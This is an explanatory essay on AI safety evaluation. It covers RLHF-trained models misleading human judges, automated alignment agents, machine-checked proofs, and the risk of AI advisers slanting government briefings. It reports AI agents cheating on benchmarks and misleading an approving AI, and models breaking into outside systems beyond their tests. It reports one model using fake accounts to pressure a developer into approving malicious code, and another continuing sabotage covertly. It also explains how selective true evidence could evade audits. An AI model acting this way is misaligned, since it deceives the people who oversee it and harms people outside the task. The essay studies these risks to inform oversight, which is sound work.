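People approved of more of the model's answers after it was trained, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On the story questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself. On programming, it wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few simple tests people tried, but was still wrong. The students spent slightly longer checking these programs than the ones written before the training, so laziness does not explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled people far less.

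They also tried a method that looks for signs of bad behavior in a model's internal activity. It detected bad code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than chance on the models trained for approval. A tool that finds deliberate deception may therefore miss errors that come from training for approval.

However, the experiment had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The reward model never saw the stories. Because the language model could rarely learn to answer correctly, it learned to give answers that sounded correct.

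Chandna and colleagues repaired the version that used a general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. The new model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign that it was learning to mislead. They did not repeat the tests with human judges or repair the other two versions, though they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They accept that training on approval can encourage a model to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how often it does.

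Wen and colleagues' percentages are therefore a poor guide to ordinary training. The repaired version suggests that a model can learn to be right instead of merely persuasive when it has the information it needs and the reward model can check its answer. But the faulty version happens to resemble the case that worries Bowkis and colleagues, in which neither the agent nor the reviewer has enough information to find the truth.

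Later research shows that AI-written papers can contain hidden errors, but not that training on approval causes them. Liu and colleagues describe a test of The AI Scientist, an early system, in which five of 12 experiments failed because of coding errors and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. In another study they cite, an auditor looking for hidden faults in AI research was right 53.7% of the time with only the finished paper, and 81.5% of the time with records of how the AI had produced it. Keeping those records and giving them to reviewers is therefore a useful safeguard, as Fujitsu's error log was in the Horizon case.

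Checking how a paper looks is much less useful. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which an AI can easily supply. *Science or Slop?* (2026) compares 390 AI-written papers with human papers on the same problems and finds that each part of a paper can look plausible while the reasoning that connects the parts fails. The best single measure picked out the AI-written paper in about 90% of pairs, but knowing who wrote a paper doesn't establish whether it is right.

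### Is plausible but wrong research the bigger danger?

Much research on AI safety concerns models that deliberately deceive people. Wentworth (2025) argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is not, is more likely to lead to disaster. In his scenario, a company builds an AI that can do useful research and asks it how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces a plausible answer that does not work. The company's researchers can't test it without building a superintelligence, so they believe it and go ahead.

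Wentworth adds several variations. The AI might flatter the researchers by arguing that their favorite ideas will work. The researchers might ask it to criticize its own proposal and receive reassuring arguments with subtle holes, because such arguments are easier to find than a real solution. They might also establish that the AI is not scheming and wrongly conclude that its research must be sound.

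An AI could be good enough to help build a superintelligence without being good enough to make one safe, because ideas for making AI more powerful are easier to test than ideas for making it safe. A company can try out an idea for a more capable model and discard it if the model does no better. It has no equally quick test of whether a safety method will still work on a much more powerful model. Even if most of the AI's ideas on both subjects were slop, the company could still progress toward superintelligence by keeping the capability ideas that worked, but it could miss the flaws in the safety ideas.

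Another objection is that slop matters less than the unsolved problem of alignment. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and companies build one anyway, the result is the same whether their AI gave a convincing wrong answer or admitted that it did not know. People can also believe in a bad safety plan without AI's help. This objection is right about a company that would go ahead regardless, but a company that would stop if its AI said "I don't know" is safer with an AI that admits ignorance.

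Making AI less prone to slop would help with safety research, but an AI that reasons more reliably is also better at making AI more powerful. If it speeds up both kinds of research equally, safety researchers gain no extra time. They may still be better off than if everyone relied on an AI that makes more mistakes, but people disagree about whether that benefit is worth the lost time.

Carlsmith is more optimistic that people can evaluate the research. He divides research into three broad types by how hard it is to evaluate. The easiest is research whose success can be measured by a number, such as how often a model lies on a test. Ordinary experimental science takes more judgment, but people have a good record of evaluating it because they can make predictions and run further experiments. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, is the hardest because people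 can only think and argue about it.

He thinks much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, and that AI could do a lot of it before anyone has to trust AI with the conceptual part. Some of that work could improve the methods for checking the rest. Companies also have commercial reasons to develop these methods, because flattering or misleading answers make AI less useful for all kinds of work.

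Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgment of risk. He also notes that people often trust a colleague's research partly because they know the colleague is trying to get it right, and that they have less reason to assume this about an AI. He and Bowkis and colleagues disagree mainly about how far good experiments can reduce the need for fuzzy judgment.

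Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible solutions. One is to train agents on easier tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of past experiments, and hope that the skill carries over to harder tasks, but nobody can confirm that it does without being able to judge the harder tasks. The other is to break a difficult judgment into smaller ones, perhaps by having two AI agents debate until a person has only one point to settle. Some of the smaller judgments will still be difficult, and existing methods do not include a way to recombine estimates whose errors are related. Carlsmith has some hope for these methods because people will at first need to evaluate research only at the level of the best human experts, not that of a superintelligence.

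### AI researchers put to the test

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* how well AI agents do when they can measure success. They gave teams of five agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.8, ten problems to fix in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and inventing facts. For each problem, the agents proposed training methods, tried them and scored the results on three to five benchmarks.

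The scoring made it difficult to succeed by improving on one benchmark alone. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

and then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together before taking a root. A method that closed half the gap on three benchmarks and none of it on a fourth would score zero. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

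The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their top method for each problem also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. A good score on one benchmark was therefore poor evidence of a real change in behavior, which supports Bowkis and colleagues' concern about substitutes.

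For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

The comparison favored the AI agents. The humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea but, unlike the agents, could not see how it performed and then improve it. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, so any AI method that worked at all would have won. The AI result was also the best of about 150 attempts. If all 150 were equally good and differed only through random noise in the scoring, the top one would typically score more than two and a half standard deviations above its true quality. Chen and colleagues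 acknowledge these limits and treat the result as evidence that agents can find many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

The agents sometimes cheated. Another AI reviewed all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI that approved proposals (some attempts involved more than one kind). None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from these attempts. But the AI that confirmed the cheating was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have had the same blind spots, and the true rate could be higher.

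A smaller trial came closer to the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design alignment training for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose its training data, so part of the gain may reflect fitting to the audit rather than greater safety.

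These results support Carlsmith's view that AI can already do useful alignment research when people can score the outcome. As Chen and colleagues point out, they do not resolve the concern raised by Bowkis and colleagues, because people had already decided what to measure. Someone still has to judge whether ten known problems and their benchmarks cover the ways a new model could be dangerous.

### Why nobody has to read a 43-million-line proof

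In mathematics, people can now rely on AI work that is far too long to read. In 2026, AI agents produced complete computer-checked proofs of two famous results. Both proofs used Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that its Claude agents proved it in Lean in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of code. According to Anthropic's technical report, people wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of the Lean, the statement of the theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it in 11 days* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been leading a separate effort to prove the theorem in Lean, compiled the code and ran the standard checks himself.

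The other result, the classification of finite simple groups, lists the basic building blocks of a large family of mathematical symmetries. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a Lean version of 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Someone reading one line a second without a break would need about 500 days to read it all.

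Checking the proof by machine also exposed a mistake that people had missed. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for one of the intermediate theorems, which they avoided by using a different argument. A human reader might accept a gap in a proof because the surrounding argument is persuasive, but Lean checks whether each step follows from the rules. Training an AI on the results of these checks therefore rewards valid proofs, barring bugs in Lean.

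Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows one such bug, which made a tiny, bogus proof of the theorem appear valid. Lean's developers have since fixed it. A fault in the checker is much easier to deal with than faults scattered through millions of lines of proof, because people can fix the checker and rerun it on the whole proof.

People also have to confirm that the code proves what its authors claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which included some Lean code. Three papers without Lean code had a sign error and were retracted. For the rest, the label "checked in Lean" is valuable evidence, but if an AI wrote the code, readers should run some tests before relying on it.

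Machine checking works for Fermat's theorem because people can read the one-line statement and agree on what it means, and because fixed rules determine whether each step is valid. The claim that a new model is not scheming can't be stated in formal language in the same way. The evidence for it comes from experiments, and the conclusion is a probability. A computer could check whether a company had combined its probabilities correctly, but not whether ten studies were as independent as the calculation assumed.

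## AI advisers with aims of their own: the case of government decisions

The mistakes in AI-written safety research could be disastrous without serving any aim, and Practice Fusion's opioid alerts served a drug company's aim. An AI model might also give bad advice because of an aim of its own that arose during training. Anthropic has considered what such a model could do inside a government, a scenario it calls "decision sabotage within major governments".

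Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* describes a model that can shape much of the information reaching important officials. The model uses this position to influence government actions in ways that increase its access and powers or serve some other interest of its own. Officials still make every decision, so any resulting catastrophe would come about through advice.

Suppose a ministry uses an AI assistant to summarize reports and brief officials, and the assistant favors giving AI systems more control over the ministry's computers. The assistant could mislead officials using only true statements. Say there are 20 equally strong pieces of evidence on the question, ten on each side, and each should multiply the odds for its side by 1.5. An official who saw all 20 would consider the two sides equally likely to be right. But if the assistant passes on seven from its preferred side and three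 from the other, and the official takes them for a fair sample, the official will be about 84% confident in the assistant's preferred side.

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) already listed this scenario. In the February report, it is one of eight "pathways", events that could later lead to a catastrophe but would not be catastrophes themselves. Most of the eight concern AI use inside Anthropic, where the company expects much of the risk to be. Anthropic thinks governments account for a large majority of the risk that remains outside AI companies.

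### How Anthropic judged the risk in February

For each pathway, Anthropic estimates how often a model would have to misbehave and how difficult the misbehavior would be. It estimates that decision sabotage would take many interactions with officials and their advisers, and rates its complexity as moderate because the model would have to choose what to show people without making its purpose obvious. Anthropic also lists three reasons to think that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, would not cause a catastrophe this way.

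| Mitigating factor | Strength, according to Anthropic | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no consistent tendency to do this | Strong | Tests found no coherent harmful goals, and the scenario requires frequent misbehavior in many settings |
| Governments restrict their use of AI | Moderate | They adopt new technology cautiously, and AI has no reputation for being highly reliable |
| Someone would notice | Weak | Anthropic sees little of how governments use its models, though officials might spot revealing reasoning or odd recommendations |

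The need for many interactions is reassuring if each one is a separate chance to catch the model. If officials have an independent 1% chance of noticing each slanted briefing, they have a 95% chance of noticing at least one of 300. Anthropic says that a handful of clear detections could lead it to remove a model from important work or monitor it much more closely. But if officials miss every slanted briefing for the same reason, for example because each one is accurate, the chances are not independent, and 300 briefings may be hardly more likely to expose the model than one.

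Anthropic considers the lack of a harmful tendency "largely sufficient to rule out risk". It had tested the model extensively before release, but its evidence about government work came from "a few very lightweight assessments". It acknowledges knowing too little about how governments use its models to test them realistically, so it is not confident that it would catch a backdoor, a hidden behavior that an adversary trains into a model and triggers later. A backdoor would serve the adversary's aim instead of the model's, but it could slant the briefings in the same way. Anthropic had seen no successful attack of this kind.

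METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's argument in March. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the overall risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". The reviewers only "mostly agree" with the argument about governments. They did not think Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough to give strong assurance that the model lacked the relevant tendencies.

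METR was concerned that Opus 4.6 could recognize artificial tests and behave differently in them. It also knew of some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. In METR's own tests on long software tasks, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR said it would have been less confident in the overall rating if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. These doubts matter more for the government pathway than for some others, because they concern the only factor that Anthropic rated as strong.

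### Are governments slow to adopt AI?

Anthropic's case also depends on governments being slow to use AI in important decisions. One reason it gives is that people do not think of AI as highly reliable, but this reason becomes weaker as AI improves. In the chatbot experiments, people who had seen an adviser get every answer right were much more willing to follow it when it was wrong.

The February report also says that Anthropic expected major governments to use Opus 4.6 "to a substantial degree" and had adapted an earlier model, as Claude Gov, for US national security work. Such use is consistent with the claim about caution only if governments use AI widely for routine tasks but keep it away from major decisions.

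Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (September 2026) reports that individual government employees and contractors were increasingly using AI to do work that once required teams of analysts. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that they were "effectively automating parts of the job within the intel apparatus". They were using Claude models less powerful than Anthropic's newest ones.

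Official caution may be a weak barrier, because an intelligence officer can start using a chatbot long before a legislature would approve one. However, Klein thought AI was making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. These cases therefore show AI doing analysts' work, not influencing ministers. This is still a risk because leaders depend on what analysts send them, and if one person with an AI model replaces a team, fewer colleagues are left to object to a slanted summary.

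Anthropic said in February that this part of its argument would be undermined by credible evidence that a major government where Claude is in use relies on any company's large language model in a way that lets the model heavily influence high-stakes decisions. The cases in Axios do not show this. But governments keep much of this work secret, so outsiders might not learn of such reliance until long after it began.

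Independent assessments have done little to fill this gap. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, not the advice these companies' models give to governments.

### Why "very low" became "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). That summer, Anthropic had found that Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

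The new rating is a smaller change than it may seem. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi recounts that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. He points out that the labels have no strict definitions, so nobody can tell how much the estimated risk rose. He is inclined to call the risk "medium".

The August assessment also covers fewer kinds of failure. In February, Anthropic included the possibility that a model makes "more innocent mistakes" in a high-stakes situation. According to thezvi, the August version explicitly excludes honest mistakes. The "low" rating would therefore not cover a catastrophe caused by sincere but wrong advice to a government.

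Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August describes catastrophic harm from use by outside organizations, including governments, as unlikely compared with harm from use inside Anthropic, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A government cannot work out the size of its own risk from this comparison.

In October, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agree that the risk was probably low, but they attribute this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they are not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly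 brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the risk will grow as models improve unless the safeguards improve too. Anthropic thinks decision sabotage requires less complex behavior than most of the other pathways, so it may become feasible relatively early. It may also be hard to tell when that happens. Axios quotes Anthropic's admission that its most concrete tests no longer detect increases in its models' abilities.

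### What 1,000 correct answers can establish

A government office could try to avoid relying on Anthropic's assessment by auditing the advice itself. Suppose experts check 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, and errors are independent, the chance of that result is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

If the error rate were 0.3%, the chance of finding no errors in 1,000 checked answers would be about 5%, and it would be smaller at higher error rates. The office can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of answers checked.

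The result applies to the next answer only if the next question is like the ones in the audit. An adviser that errs only when it gains from the error breaks this condition. Suppose the office asks 100,000 questions a year, ten of which affect how much power AI systems will have. A wrong answer to any of those ten would cost $1 billion, while a wrong answer to any other would cost $1,000. The table compares two advisers that each make ten errors a year.

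| | Ordinary tool with ten errors at random | Adviser that is wrong only on the ten crucial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Chance that an audit of 1,000 random answers finds no errors | 90% | 90% |
| Expected errors on the crucial questions | 0.001 | 10 |
| Expected cost per year | about $1 million | about $10 billion |

The audit is right that both advisers have error rates below 0.3%, but one does about 10,000 times as much damage. The reason is that the average cost depends on where the errors fall as well as how many there are:

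average cost per answer = error rate × average stakes + covariance of errors and stakes

The stakes of a question are the harm a wrong answer would do. The covariance between errors and stakes is zero when the two are unrelated, and positive when errors fall mostly on the highest-stakes questions. A random audit estimates the error rate well, but it gives almost no information about the covariance if those questions are rare.

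Ordinary tools can also fail on cases unlike those in the audit, as the mortgage-rating models did when house prices fell nationwide. Important decisions often arise in unfamiliar circumstances, such as wars and financial crises, so even a tool with no aim can make its worst mistakes when they do the most harm. But the tool does not select those cases. Engineers can simulate a housing slump to see whether the model fails, and it will make the same mistakes in a real one. An adviser with an aim might answer well in a test but give a bad answer when it stands to gain.

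The office could check every important decision instead of a random sample. In the example, experts who checked the ten crucial answers would find ten errors. This works if the office can identify the questions on which the model stands to gain, and if the experts can judge the answers. An official might overlook a routine decision about computer permissions, although it could matter a great deal to an AI seeking more access. If a briefing is slanted by what it leaves out, experts would have to go back to the original evidence, because the briefing would contain no false statements.

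An audit can miss the cases that matter even when there is no intent to deceive. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins. As Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains, that search missed a set of tests that also had internet access, one of which contained a fourth break-in. The company then searched about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other incidents as serious. A slanted briefing may not leave traces that a computer can search for, such as the web addresses left by a break-in.

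### Can a model mislead decision-makers, and will it do so unprompted?

In *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024), Benton and colleagues at Anthropic told a Claude model to mislead people and tested whether it could steer them into the wrong choice in a fictional business decision. When the model pushed harder, it changed more decisions but also made people more suspicious. The researchers concluded that simple precautions were enough for the models of the time, which are now long out of date, but that stronger precautions would probably be necessary soon. Because they gave the model its aim, as in the later experiments with manipulative chatbots, the results concern a model's ability to mislead people and not its inclination to do so.

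Newer tests provide some evidence about whether models are inclined to sabotage. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes tests of Claude Mythos Preview by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model did not begin sabotage on its own when testers gave it a research task. But when they gave it work that had already moved partway toward sabotage, it continued twice as often as earlier models, and in most of those cases covertly.

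A government assistant would often continue work from an earlier session, so a tendency to continue sabotage could make a single act of sabotage more damaging. Something would still have to cause that first act. The tests are therefore better evidence that a model might continue someone else's sabotage than that it would start its own.

An official could also give a model a harmful aim by accident. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (February 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 seemed more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants in some tests where researchers told it to "single-mindedly optimize a narrow objective". An official who told an AI adviser to get a policy approved by any means might get similar behavior. METR also lists deception by Opus 4.6 in a simulated vending business, though the model sometimes indicated that it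 thought it was in a game.

The closest known case to an AI manipulating a real person unprompted came in a test by the AI Security Institute, reported in August. The testers asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, deliberately gave it internet access, and switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic uses for its general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

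This is evidence that a capable model may manipulate someone without being told to. It is weaker evidence for decision sabotage, because the testers had given the model a goal and the developer was not relying on it for advice. Slanting government policy would also require the model to pursue the same aim in many separate conversations, perhaps for months.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognized that they were being tested. The improvement may carry over to government offices if it came from training. Good behavior in a test the models recognized is much weaker evidence of how they would act when they believed the situation was real.

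### Does the lack of a known case show that the risk is small?

A sceptic can reply that nobody has shown a deployed model pursuing an aim of its own through its advice. The misconduct in these tests mostly served a particular task, whereas decision sabotage requires a lasting interest in what a government does. On this view, governments should worry more about honest mistakes and paid influence because there is much better evidence for both.

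The lack of a known case is stronger evidence that none exists if people would probably have discovered one. Suppose there was a 10% chance that some model in government use was slanting its advice. If investigators would have exposed it 90% of the time, the lack of a known case lowers that chance to about 1%. If they would have exposed it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%.

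For secret government work, the lower figure seems more realistic. Anthropic did not discover one of the break-ins, which happened in January, until August. As thezvi observes, the company noticed none of them until events at OpenAI prompted it to review past tests. A slanted briefing would be less conspicuous than a break-in, and Anthropic would be less likely to see it. Investigators might also lack an equivalent of the emails that revealed Practice Fusion's motive, although a model's written reasoning could sometimes provide one.

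The absence of known cases is better evidence against crude or widespread manipulation than against rare, targeted manipulation. If models often slanted their advice clumsily to serve their own aims, some of their many users would probably have noticed a pattern. Rare slanted advice to a few important offices would be much easier to miss, but a model would have to be more selective and consistent than any has been shown to be.

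Governments could get better evidence of slant by having separate teams check some briefings against the original material and judge which side each briefing favored. Suppose a fair adviser would favor each side half the time, and a slanted one would favor its preferred side 60% of the time. With about 200 independent comparisons, a standard statistical test would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the teams would have to guess what the model might be trying to achieve, because a test for bias between two political parties would not reveal a preference for giving AI systems more access.
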